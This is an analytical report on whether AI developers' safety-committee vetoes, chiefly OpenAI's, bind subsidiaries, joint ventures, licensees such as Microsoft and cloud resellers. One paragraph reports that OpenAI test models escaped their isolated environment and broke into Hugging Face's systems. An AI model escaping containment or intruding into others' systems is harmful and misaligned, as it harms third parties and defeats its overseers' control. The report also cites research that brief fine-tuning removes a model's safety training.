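# AI deployment through partners, licensees and affiliates outside a developer's safety veto

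## What a safety veto is and whose actions it covers

A safety veto is a committee's binding power to stop or delay a developer's release of an AI model on safety grounds. The developer is the company that trains the model, and the committee may belong to its board or to the board of a parent organization. Many companies have committees that advise on safety, but a veto requires management to wait even when it disagrees and the delay costs money.

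Developers also reach users through partners, which are separate companies that offer the developer's model. A partner may hold a license to use the model or the intellectual property behind it, sell access through its cloud service, or own a venture jointly with the developer. Some partners pass their customers' requests to computers that the developer runs. Others hold the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and can run the model without the developer if they also have the code to do so.

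Deployment means making a model available for use, whether to a company's own staff or to outsiders, but contracts and laws define its scope differently. Two of OpenAI's policies also differ in scope. Its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide when a model is safe to release, also covers models in internal use. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, mostly covers models that outsiders can use. This comparison comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of lawyers and advocates critical of OpenAI's restructuring.

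### Three kinds of actor

Whether a veto stops a particular release depends on who is doing the releasing.

A safety veto most clearly covers the developer's own actions. The committee gets its power from the developer's charter, its board's resolutions or a contract the developer has signed, and management has to comply.

A controlled affiliate is a company whose decisions the developer can direct, usually because the developer owns a majority of the shares or can appoint the board. The committee needs the developer to instruct the affiliate, but it doesn't need the affiliate's agreement, because the developer can replace directors who ignore the instruction.

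An independent company owes the developer only what it has promised by contract. If the contract has no term about safety halts, a committee's decision to halt a model does not bind that company. A developer can try to close this gap with a flow-down clause, a contract term that extends a duty the developer is under to a partner and those the partner supplies, but the partner has to sign it.

A partner stays in this last group even if it owns part of the developer. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI's stock after the 2025 restructuring, slightly more than the 26% held by the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft would count as a controlled affiliate only if OpenAI controlled it.

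### The wording of OpenAI's mandate

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is the clearest example of a committee with a safety veto. It is part of a two-layer structure in which a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation (formerly OpenAI, Inc.), sits above OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a type of for-profit company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that Delaware lets a PBC's directors pursue stockholders' financial interests alongside the interests of people the company materially affects and a public benefit named in its charter. Directors must weigh these against each other, and the basic form does not require them to put safety first.

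OpenAI's version has extra terms because the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, asked for them when they reviewed its plan to turn its commercial arm into a PBC. In October 2025 each agreed not to object, in return for commitments. The nonprofit kept a special class of stock that gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, so its control doesn't rest on its 26% stake. Both the nonprofit and other shareholders can remove directors, but the other shareholders need a two-thirds vote and can remove only up to a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

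The memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI sets out the exact terms of the veto. Three of its paragraphs are relevant, and each has a different scope.

Under paragraph 8, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders, when they deal with "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The same rule applies to the decisions of the SSC's members. It does not apply to a partner's directors, who will normally have their own shareholders to answer to.

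Paragraph 9 makes the SSC a committee of the nonprofit and gives it two powers. The first is to oversee and review the "safety and security processes and practices of the Corporation and its controlled affiliates" in developing and deploying models. This power comes from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on September 15, 2024. The memorandum does not define "the Corporation," but the term most likely means the nonprofit, since the nonprofit's board passed the resolution. The PBC and the companies it controls would then be controlled affiliates.

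The second power is a veto. The PBC and the nonprofit were to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over "PBC actions relating to safety and security". This power is narrower than the first, because the SSC can look into the practices of every controlled affiliate but can refuse approval only for what the PBC does. The difference is decisive for an independent company but may be small for a wholly owned subsidiary, since the PBC usually has to do something (supply the model, instruct the board) before the subsidiary can release anything.

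Paragraph 11 confirms that the SSC can require safety measures, and that these can go as far as "halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the model out. Risk thresholds are the levels of dangerous capability at which OpenAI's own policy requires safeguards or a stop. A partner that agreed only to withhold models that fail those thresholds would therefore have agreed to less than the SSC can require of OpenAI.

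Paragraph 11 does not say whose releases of OpenAI models the SSC can halt, but it is hard to read it as covering everyone's. A committee can require things only of those who owe it compliance, and the contract behind the approval right is between the PBC and the nonprofit. No partner signed the memorandum, which is between the attorney general and OpenAI, and paragraph 23, though mostly boilerplate about other lawsuits, limits its terms to the parties.

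Delaware's commitments are similar. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes a committee that stays with the nonprofit, oversees "OpenAI and its controlled affiliates", and can halt releases even when the thresholds would allow them. Coverage again depends on control, and neither state announced a commitment about companies that OpenAI only does business with.

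The contract that creates the approval right would settle much of this. As of September 2026 OpenAI had not published it, according to Not For Private Gain, and no copy seems to have appeared since. The 2024 resolution is also secret. California's attorney general should have the contract, because the memorandum obliges OpenAI to provide it promptly, but the public can't check how it defines "safety and security" or "PBC actions". The coalition has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the SSC reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. The answer would help show whether the SSC has a say over partners when OpenAI takes them on. It does if signing a deal to supply a powerful customer counts as an action relating to safety and security, but not if only launches count.

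### The committee's record

The SSC initially had less power. When Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, OpenAI described the committee's job as "making recommendations on critical safety and security decisions", and chief executive Sam Altman was a member. Altman later left the committee and Kolter became its chair. Under the memorandum, the chair cannot sit on the PBC's board but may observe all its meetings.

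Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that the committee could ask for delays "until certain mitigations are met", but declined to say whether it ever had. On May 12, 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, he said, a model was held up while the committee waited for information or more data it had requested before its final review. He also testified that there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain quotes the exchange from the trial transcript.

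This is evidence that the committee does something, but weaker evidence that it has a veto. The word "requested" doesn't imply binding power, and when management agrees to every request, an outsider can't tell whether the committee has that power or gives advice that management willingly takes. The difference would show only when management wanted to go ahead and the committee refused. There is also no public account of which models Kolter meant or whether a partner already had them.

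The committee may also lack the capacity to follow OpenAI, let alone its partners. It had four members in late 2025. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who advises the US government on AI testing, and made him a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. According to the critical *OpenAI Report Card*, he and Kolter are the only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors who don't also sit on the PBC's board. The members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff.

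Models can also cause harm before they are released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is not public whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier failures of isolation. Those failures were within its remit, which covers development, but an order to halt a release would not have affected models already running inside the company. The same applies to a partner that runs a model internally before offering it to customers. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders cannot yet verify much about the veto.

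### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic is also a PBC, but it has a trust where OpenAI has a nonprofit. Anthropic says the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove directors, and describes the Trust's work as selecting directors and advising the board and leadership. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that before the company went public in November 2026, the Trust was responsible for filling four of the seven board seats, one of which was vacant in October. If the trustees disliked a release, they could replace directors, which is slow, or try to persuade them.

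Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), an article from the Wall Street Journal, describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions. It is unclear whether these include model releases, and the trust agreement is not public. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that the founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. On this evidence, the Trust has a good deal of power over who runs Anthropic but no established veto over what the company releases.

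Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) classes as a traditional for-profit corporation, unlike the other two. An ordinary corporation can still give an internal safety committee the final say on releases, but the management that grants this power can usually take it back. It is unclear whether any body at Google DeepMind has that power now.

OpenAI's committee is therefore the example to use here, though its powers may be unusual. Whether partners fall outside a developer's veto is only a question where the developer has one.

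### Handing over a model and releasing it

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and sends the weights to a licensee, whose contract lets it build products on the model. In March the committee sees worrying test results and halts the release. The developer keeps the model out of its own app, but the licensee, which never agreed to follow the committee's decisions, launches its product in April.

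Nobody defied the committee. The developer signed the contract and sent the weights. In OpenAI's terms, these were PBC actions, and the SSC could have refused to approve them if they counted as relating to safety and security. The April launch was the licensee's act. A veto over the developer covers handing over the model, but not what the partner later does with it, unless the partner has agreed that it should.

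The committee therefore has the most power before the developer hands over the model, when the committee knows least about how the model behaves in use. By then, the developer may already have signed a contract to deliver every model it makes for some years. In that case, the committee can still refuse a delivery, but the refusal may put the developer in breach of contract.

The memorandum doesn't define "release". A company might count only a public launch as a release and regard sending weights privately to one partner as a transfer. Paragraph 11 would then give the committee no power to halt the delivery, even though that is the only point at which halting would work. Stopping it would depend on the approval right in paragraph 9, which covers actions and not just releases, but whose terms are secret.

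The veto's reach also depends on whose systems run the model. With developer-run hosting, the developer runs the model on systems it operates, though a cloud company may sell access to it. The developer never fully hands the model over, because it still produces every answer, and an order to stop can take effect the same day. With partner-run hosting, the cloud company runs the model on its own systems and may be the only party that sees how customers use it. An order to the developer doesn't switch those systems off. A partner with enough access may also make a derived model by fine-tuning the original (training it further) or by training another model on its outputs, and the committee will have reviewed at most the original.

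A model can reach users through another company by four main routes:

- A subsidiary is usually a controlled affiliate, so the developer can pass the committee's decision down as an order.
- A joint venture is a company with two or more owners, and the developer's power to stop it depends on its shares and on any reserved matters, which are decisions that the venture may not take without a named owner's consent.
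- Under a license, an independent company such as Microsoft, which has rights to OpenAI's models, may build and release products of its own, within whatever limits the contract sets.
- In cloud resale, a cloud company sells its customers access to the developer's model, and either company may be the one running it.

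## Subsidiaries and joint ventures

A subsidiary is legally a separate company, even if it shares its parent's name, offices and staff. It has its own board, owns its own property and signs its own contracts. A safety committee's decision binds the developer but doesn't automatically bind its subsidiaries. The developer has to use its rights as an owner to apply the decision to them, and those rights get weaker as other owners take stakes.

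### How a parent gives orders

Delaware law, which governs OpenAI, Anthropic and many other large American companies, puts the board in charge of the company and lets the shareholders choose the board. A parent that owns all the shares of a subsidiary usually fills the board with its own employees, so the directors normally follow the parent's instructions. If they refuse, the parent can usually replace them by written consent, without a meeting, and this can take as little as an afternoon.

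In *Anadarko Petroleum v. Panhandle Eastern* (1988), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary need only manage it in the best interests of the parent and the parent's shareholders. They can therefore withdraw a profitable product if the parent wants them to, though the subsidiary may have to pay damages if the withdrawal breaches its contracts with customers.

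Once outsiders own some of a subsidiary's shares, its directors owe duties to the company and all its shareholders, and a controlling shareholder may not use its control to benefit itself at the others' expense. The classic Delaware case is *Sinclair Oil v. Levien* (1971). Sinclair owned about 97% of a subsidiary that produced oil in Venezuela. It made the subsidiary pay very large dividends, which the court allowed because every shareholder received a proportionate share. Sinclair also kept the subsidiary from enforcing a contract that required another Sinclair company to buy the subsidiary's oil. Only Sinclair gained from that, so it had to prove that this was fair to the subsidiary, and it could not.

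A safety halt could resemble either half of that case. If the developer withdraws a model everywhere, including from its own app, all the subsidiary's shareholders lose in proportion to their holdings, and a court would probably defer to the decision. If the developer stops the subsidiary from selling a model but keeps selling it directly to the same customers, the halt looks like a way of taking the subsidiary's business. The developer would also risk liability if it had promised to supply the subsidiary with models, broke the promise and then told the subsidiary's board not to sue.

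Minority owners can therefore make a halt expensive, but they can rarely prevent one. Their usual remedy is damages, awarded long after the halt, and a judge seems very unlikely to order a company to release a model that a safety committee thinks is dangerous. The developer can also reduce the risk when it sets up the company, because Delaware lets the owners of a limited liability company, a more flexible form than a corporation, agree to remove most of these duties.

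### Reserved matters and deadlock

The owners of a joint venture usually agree in advance which decisions each of them can block. Their agreement lists these "reserved matters", which typically include issuing new shares, borrowing large sums, setting the annual budget, changing the business and signing contracts with one of the owners. The lists mostly protect the owners' financial interests. A developer that wants its safety committee's decisions to bind the venture has to ask for a less common term, such as a rule that the venture may not offer any new model without the developer's consent.

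The developer has much more freedom to consider its own interests if it holds this consent right as an owner than if it relies on the directors it appoints. Directors owe their duties to the venture, and a director who votes against a profitable launch on the orders of another company's committee may breach them.

A reserved matter is also limited because it lets the developer block new decisions but not reverse earlier ones. If the committee finds a problem before launch, the developer can refuse consent and keep the model off the market. If it finds one after launch, the venture has to decide to withdraw the product, which the other owner can refuse, and a deadlock leaves the product on sale. To cover both cases, the developer needs a separate right to suspend a product after launch.

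Joint venture agreements usually have a deadlock procedure. The dispute may go to the two chief executives, then to a mediator. If that fails, one owner may be able to name a price at which the other must either sell its shares or buy the first owner's. In Delaware, either owner of a 50/50 joint venture corporation can ask a court to dissolve it. These procedures are slow compared with a software release, and a forced sale can leave the developer with no stake. For safety, the important term is the one that determines whether the model stays on or off during the dispute.

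### One halt at four levels of ownership

Suppose a company that sells an AI assistant to hospitals plans to launch the developer's newest model on Friday. The company holds its own copy of the weights, so the developer can't simply switch the model off. On Monday the developer's safety committee orders a halt.

If the developer owns 100% of a company, that company is a controlled affiliate. The committee needs the developer's management to relay its order to the company, but it doesn't need anyone else's agreement. It can't vote the developer's shares itself, so if management stalls, the committee has to enforce its veto against the developer.

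If the developer owns 60%, the company is normally still a controlled affiliate, and the same instruction should stop the launch. Before relying on this, the committee would want to know whether the investors who own the other 40% have negotiated reserved matters. If they can veto changes to the business plan, and the plan includes Friday's launch, the developer's majority may not be enough. Otherwise, the main extra requirement is a written safety reason that the directors can show to the investors, and perhaps later to a court.

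A 50/50 joint venture is not a controlled affiliate by shareholding alone. If a launch still needs both owners' consent, the developer can withhold it. If both owners have already approved the launch, the developer needs a right to suspend it. Without that right, the joint venture can go ahead before the owners' chief executives have even spoken. The committee therefore needs one agreement that gives the developer the right to suspend and another that obliges the developer to use it when the committee says so.

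A company in which the developer holds 27% is independent unless the developer has some special power over its board. The developer may have one or two directors, who can argue against the launch but can be outvoted. To stop the launch, the committee needs either a promise from the company or a reserved matter that covers model releases. The developer is then in much the same position as a licensor with no shares.

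The percentages in this example represent votes, which don't always match economic ownership, as the OpenAI Foundation's control of OpenAI shows. The gap is even wider at Anthropic. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' majority of general votes comes from a single share with no economic rights, and the shares that let the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the directors also carry no economic rights. Tests based on general votes and on board seats would therefore identify different controllers of Anthropic.

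Delaware adopted a more precise test in 2025 for transactions in which a controlling stockholder has a conflict of interest. A stockholder counts as controlling if it has a majority of the votes, the right to choose a majority of the board, or at least a third of the votes along with managerial authority that gives it power equivalent to a majority holder's. A 27% owner with no special rights over the board does not count as controlling, however influential it is. OpenAI's memorandum with California uses the phrase "controlled affiliates", which may not mean the same thing, and other laws have different definitions of affiliates.

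### The ventures OpenAI and Anthropic have set up

OpenAI owns half of SB OAI Japan, a joint venture with SoftBank that launched in November 2025. The other half belongs to C Holdings, which SoftBank Corp. and its parent jointly own, according to the launch announcement (SoftBank Group, 2025). Under the original plan, which SoftBank Group (2025) announced in February 2025, SoftBank would spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products for its own companies, and the venture would sell a customized version to major Japanese firms.

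The announcement lists no reserved matters and describes no deadlock procedure, but Japanese law supplies some default rules. SB OAI Japan is a *godo kaisha*, a form similar to a limited liability company. Unless its articles provide otherwise, decisions require a majority of members, regardless of how much each has invested, so with two members both must agree. Either member can carry out ordinary business alone unless the other objects before it is completed. If SB OAI Japan kept these defaults, OpenAI could block a launch, and SoftBank's side could block a formal decision to withdraw a product. OpenAI would have a veto but not control, so the venture would probably fall outside the "controlled affiliates" that the SSC oversees.

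This may matter little for stopping a model, because the venture appears to have access to OpenAI's models but not their weights. Its product, Crystal intelligence, combines OpenAI's business products with help installing them. SoftBank (2026) announced in February that the venture was building on Frontier, OpenAI's platform for creating and managing AI agents, and planned to offer "proprietary groups of AI agents". Such agents are normally software that sends requests to a model. If OpenAI turned the model off, they would have to switch to another or stop working.

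The OpenAI Deployment Company, launched in May 2026, is closer to the 60% case. It sends engineers into businesses to connect OpenAI's models to their data, tools and working practices. It has 19 outside partners, led by the private equity firm TPG, and more than $4 billion of initial investment. OpenAI (2026) calls the company "majority-owned and controlled by OpenAI" but doesn't give the exact share or the terms of the board. By that description, it is a controlled affiliate, so the SSC can review its safety practices, and OpenAI should be able to order it to stop using a model.

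The outside investors have unusual terms. The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company, a $10bn enterprise AI bet* (2026) reports a guaranteed return of 17.5% a year for five years, which would be $700 million a year on $4 billion. If OpenAI stands behind the guarantee, the investors have less to lose from a halt and so less reason to sue over one. But OpenAI would then owe the money even if the venture had no model to sell, which would give its management another reason to resist the committee.

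Many of the investors also have an interest in the venture's customers. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity* (2026) explains that private equity firms attract AI developers because they can bring in the companies they own as customers. OpenAI says its partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. A halt could therefore harm an investor both through its stake in the venture and by stopping systems at companies it owns.

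Anthropic's equivalent is Ode, which it announced in May 2026 with the private equity firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. Small (2026), in *Anthropic Just Unveiled a $1.5 Billion AI Joint Venture With Wall Street*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman were each investing about $300 million, and Goldman Sachs $150 million. If ownership is proportional to investment, Anthropic would own about 20% of the $1.5 billion venture, less than in the 27% case. But Anthropic could have received extra shares or votes for its technology and name. In its launch release, Hellman & Friedman (2026) calls Ode a "standalone company" and gives no ownership figures.

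Ode also seems to rely on access to Claude, Anthropic's model, that Anthropic could cut off. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman* (2026) describes engineers from Anthropic and the venture building systems around Claude for mid-sized firms such as community banks and regional health systems. It also places the venture in the same partner network as Accenture, Deloitte and PwC, which suggests that Anthropic treats it much like other consultancies. According to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm*, Ode is "Claude-first" but uses rival models where Claude doesn't fit. Losing access to Claude would therefore hurt Ode without ending its business. It might also move Ode's customers to a competitor's model, which Anthropic doesn't control.

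Anthropic may repeat the arrangement in Europe. *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of a planned venture with the private equity firm Hg, with hubs in London and Berlin. The venture's ownership is not yet clear.

None of these companies has announced that a venture holds model weights, and a consultancy has little need for them. This resolves much of the worry about joint ventures, because a developer that runs the model itself can stop serving the venture's customers just as it can stop serving its own, whoever controls the venture. In OpenAI's case, serving those customers is clearly a PBC action, which the SSC can veto. This is less reassuring if customers reach the model through a cloud company that runs it. A developer that has promised continuous supply may also have to pay for breaking that promise.

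Withdrawing a model in use is harder than halting a new one, because customers have built systems that depend on it. If a new model is halted, a clinic that relies on Claude for its medical records can stay on the old one. But suddenly losing the model it already uses, in the middle of a working day, would pose some risk to patients. A committee would probably want the developer to keep a safe replacement ready.

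Control still matters for overseeing how a venture uses a model. A model that passes every test may be dangerous once an engineer connects it to a bank's payment system with too few checks. The SSC can review how the Deployment Company makes such connections because OpenAI controls that company. The SSC probably has no such right at SB OAI Japan unless the venture agreement grants one. Without that right, OpenAI could cut off access only if it learned of the problem some other way.

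### Google DeepMind and Google Cloud

So far, the committee has been at the parent company. At Google, however, a well-known safety commitment began in a subsidiary, while another part of the group sells the models.

Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up, in 2014. Time magazine reported in August 2024 that DeepMind's leaders had secured a promise in the deal that nobody would use their technology for military or surveillance purposes. In 2019, *1843*, The Economist's sister magazine, had reported on an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement from the time of the sale, which was supposed to give an ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. Google has published neither commitment, so it is hard to tell how binding they were or whom they bound.

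Even a binding promise would have been hard to enforce. A subsidiary has no power over its parent except what the parent grants by contract, and the parent chooses the subsidiary's board. DeepMind's founders were best placed to complain, but they had become Google employees. They spent years asking for more legal independence, and in 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind. The combined laboratory develops Gemini, which Google Cloud sells, and it is no longer clear which technology a promise about "DeepMind's" work would cover.

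The conflict became public over Google Cloud's military customers. In May 2024 nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, signed an internal letter that Time later described. They were worried by reports that Google was selling cloud and AI services to the Israeli military under a contract called Project Nimbus. They asked management to investigate whether militaries and weapons makers were using Google Cloud, cut off their access to DeepMind's technology, and create a body to prevent such use in future.

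Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, responded at a staff meeting in June. She said that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI applications for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google Cloud's customers had to follow its terms of service, according to notes that Time saw. Her commitment covered only DeepMind's own actions, and the terms of service were Google Cloud's. Google Cloud could still sell general-purpose models to a military, which was what the staff had objected to. Google told Time that Nimbus was not aimed at sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. In August, employees told the magazine that they had received no meaningful response.

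Google then relaxed its public policy. In February 2025 it dropped a list, part of its AI principles since 2018, of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and runs Google DeepMind, co-wrote a post announcing the new principles and arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. In April the Financial Times reported that about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff were trying to join a union, partly over military sales. In July the Pentagon gave Google a contract worth up to $200 million. In December the Pentagon made a government version of Gemini the first model on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for military and civilian staff.

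The developer and seller belong to the same corporate group, but the commitment did not stop these sales because a subsidiary has no authority over its parent. To hold Google Cloud to the 2014 promise, DeepMind would have needed what an outside developer needs from a partner: a contract that names the forbidden uses, a right to withhold the model, and someone outside Google's management who could enforce both.

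## Licenses: Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models

A license is permission to do something that the owner of intellectual property (IP) could otherwise forbid. Microsoft has had one from OpenAI since 2019, and the two companies have rewritten it at least four times. OpenAI doesn't control Microsoft, so it can stop Microsoft from releasing a model only if the license gives it grounds to.

### What a license can grant

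A developer can grant several rights over a model, together or separately. The most limited is API access, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model the developer runs. The customer can launch a product without asking the developer, but the developer can still switch the model off.

That switch doesn't work on a licensee that has the weights and the inference code (the program that uses the weights to produce answers). But to put the model in its own products, the licensee also needs a right to commercialize it. A testing laboratory may hold weights to study a model, and a cloud company may hold them to host it, without either having that right.

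A right to modify the model lets the licensee fine-tune it, and a little fine-tuning can undo much of a model's safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. OpenAI could have screened the examples because they used its fine-tuning service, but it couldn't have done so if they had held the weights.

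Some licenses also let the licensee build other derived models, for instance by training a new model on the original's outputs. Developers rarely give ordinary customers this right. OpenAI's standard terms forbid customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models.

A right to sublicense lets the licensee pass its rights on to others. In the United States, the holder of a non-exclusive copyright or patent license generally can't do this unless the license allows it. Sublicensing is hard to reverse because the developer may have no contract with the company that ends up with the model.

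A licensee can deploy a model without asking the developer only if it has a copy of the model and the right to commercialize it. If the licensee can also modify the model, it can deploy a version the developer has never tested. A license can limit this freedom by requiring the developer's approval before each launch.

A license to future models is also of little use until the developer delivers them, and a developer that hasn't promised delivery can withhold a model it is worried about.

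### 2019: one model for one year

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI's for-profit arm. OpenAI announced it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" (AGI is artificial general intelligence), with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercializing them. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology" and would not license one if doing so was contrary to its mission. On this account, OpenAI didn't need a veto over Microsoft's releases because it could assess each technology before deciding whether to share it.

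The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The judge had summarized it that January in an order available on FindLaw as *Elon Musk, et al., Plaintiffs, v. Samuel Altman, et al., Defendants*. Under the contract, Microsoft would build a supercomputer to train OpenAI's models and be OpenAI's only cloud computing supplier. In return, Microsoft received an exclusive license to commercialize one model for one year, during which OpenAI could not make that model open source.

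The best-known license from this period covered GPT-3, a language model OpenAI built in 2020. GPT-3 may have been the one model in the contract, though the judge's summary doesn't name it. The license was exclusive, but OpenAI continued to offer GPT-3 through its own API, as InfoQ's *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model* (2020) explains. Unlike API customers, Microsoft got access to the underlying code, according to a company spokesperson quoted in the newsletter Dynamically Typed.

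Sam Altman described the deal in a text message to Musk that October: "We gave MSFT a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products". The message is among the exhibits in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Microsoft therefore had a copy of the model and commercial rights to it. Altman assured Musk that OpenAI could still release its own work, but didn't mention whether OpenAI could stop Microsoft from releasing it.

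The contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to The Verge (2026). The definition closely follows OpenAI's 2018 charter. Microsoft's commercial rights did not extend to a system that met it.

According to the 2023 version of OpenAI's web page about its structure, the nonprofit's board was to decide when AGI had arrived. The board could therefore deny Microsoft a model by determining that it was AGI. Neither the judge's summary nor The Verge's report identifies who was to make that decision.

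This clause was the closest thing in the license to a safety veto over Microsoft, but it depended on what a model could do rather than how dangerous it was. A model that could help an amateur make a pathogen but was poor at most office work would still have been licensed to Microsoft. The board also couldn't use the clause to get an extra month of testing unless it was willing to declare that OpenAI had achieved its founding goal.

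The judge's summary mentions no separate safety condition. That is weak evidence that there was none, since the summary covers the license in part of one sentence.

### 2021 and 2023: wider rights and a test based on profit

In March 2021 Microsoft invested another $2 billion, and the companies amended the contract to expand Microsoft's rights to commercialize OpenAI's IP. In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion more, and a second amendment expanded its IP rights further. The judge's order, as published by FindLaw, doesn't describe either expansion in detail.

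By the spring of 2023, Microsoft had moved well beyond one model. Its Bing search engine was running on GPT-4, and it was adding OpenAI's technology to Word and Excel. That November, when OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft had all the rights it needed to continue the work if OpenAI disappeared. Nadella was trying to calm customers and may have overstated Microsoft's rights. Even so, his remark is hard to reconcile with Brockman's account, in which OpenAI could decide what to license one technology at a time.

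The 2023 agreement also changed the AGI clause. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under the agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Simon Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) quotes the report. Wired reported in June 2025 that this profit test existed alongside the older definition. OpenAI's board could still declare AGI by itself under the charter's definition, but Microsoft had to agree that a system had passed the profit test.

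A profit test is even further from a safety test than the original definition, because a harmless model that sold very well might pass it and a dangerous model with no obvious market would not. If Wired's account is right, Microsoft also gained a say in whether its own license ended.

### October 2025: rights that outlast AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft next revised the license as part of OpenAI's restructuring, which needed Microsoft's consent. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft's rights to its models and products would run through 2032 and would now include "models post-AGI, with appropriate safety guardrails". AGI had previously been the only exclusion from Microsoft's rights. The guardrails condition is the only safety term in the published list.

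If OpenAI had declared AGI and an independent panel of experts had verified it, Microsoft would have lost its exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its rights to OpenAI's research, but it would have kept a license to the models. The published description of the panel's job was limited to verifying that OpenAI had reached AGI and did not mention judging whether the AGI was safe to release.

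The agreement also divided OpenAI's IP into two categories, with a different end date for Microsoft's rights to each. "Research IP" meant "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems", and included models "intended for internal deployment or research only". Microsoft's rights to Research IP would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Research IP did not include model architecture, weights, inference code, fine-tuning code or data center technology.

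The announcement adds that Microsoft "retains these non-Research IP rights", so the list of exclusions doesn't mean that Microsoft lacks rights to those items. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on AI computing, found the split unclear and asked whether Microsoft has both kinds of rights on different terms. That seems the best reading, and it would give Microsoft rights to the weights, the code that runs them and the code that fine-tunes them, which is everything it needs to operate and modify a model without OpenAI's help.

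Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it used OpenAI's IP to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be "subject to compute thresholds", which were probably ceilings on the amount of calculation used to train a model. OpenAI gave no figure, but said the thresholds were significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time. Microsoft could therefore have used OpenAI's methods to build a model as large as any then on the market without reaching the thresholds.

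These terms seemed settled for about six months. On February 27, 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and partners, the two companies said in a joint statement that nothing had changed, including Microsoft's exclusive license, the contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining it.

### April 2026: a license without AGI

Two months later the companies amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products would continue through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft published the same terms. Neither company mentioned AGI, the expert panel, research IP or safety guardrails.

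Willison concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was dead. Strictly, the phrase applies only to the payments, but the rest of the clause now has little effect. Under the October terms, Microsoft's exclusive license would have become non-exclusive once AGI was reached, and the April amendment made it non-exclusive regardless of AGI.

Two parts of the old clause could still apply. Microsoft's research rights were to end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030. If the panel no longer exists, the 2030 date may be the only remaining limit. The compute thresholds applied until someone declared AGI, so they may now last as long as the license, or they may have ended with the rest of the clause. Neither company has publicly clarified this.

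Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* reports that OpenAI wanted to sell through more companies and prepare for a stock market listing, while Microsoft wanted to depend less on one developer. The change also affects safety, because once the license is non-exclusive, OpenAI can give similar rights to other companies, and each new contract would need its own term on safety halts.

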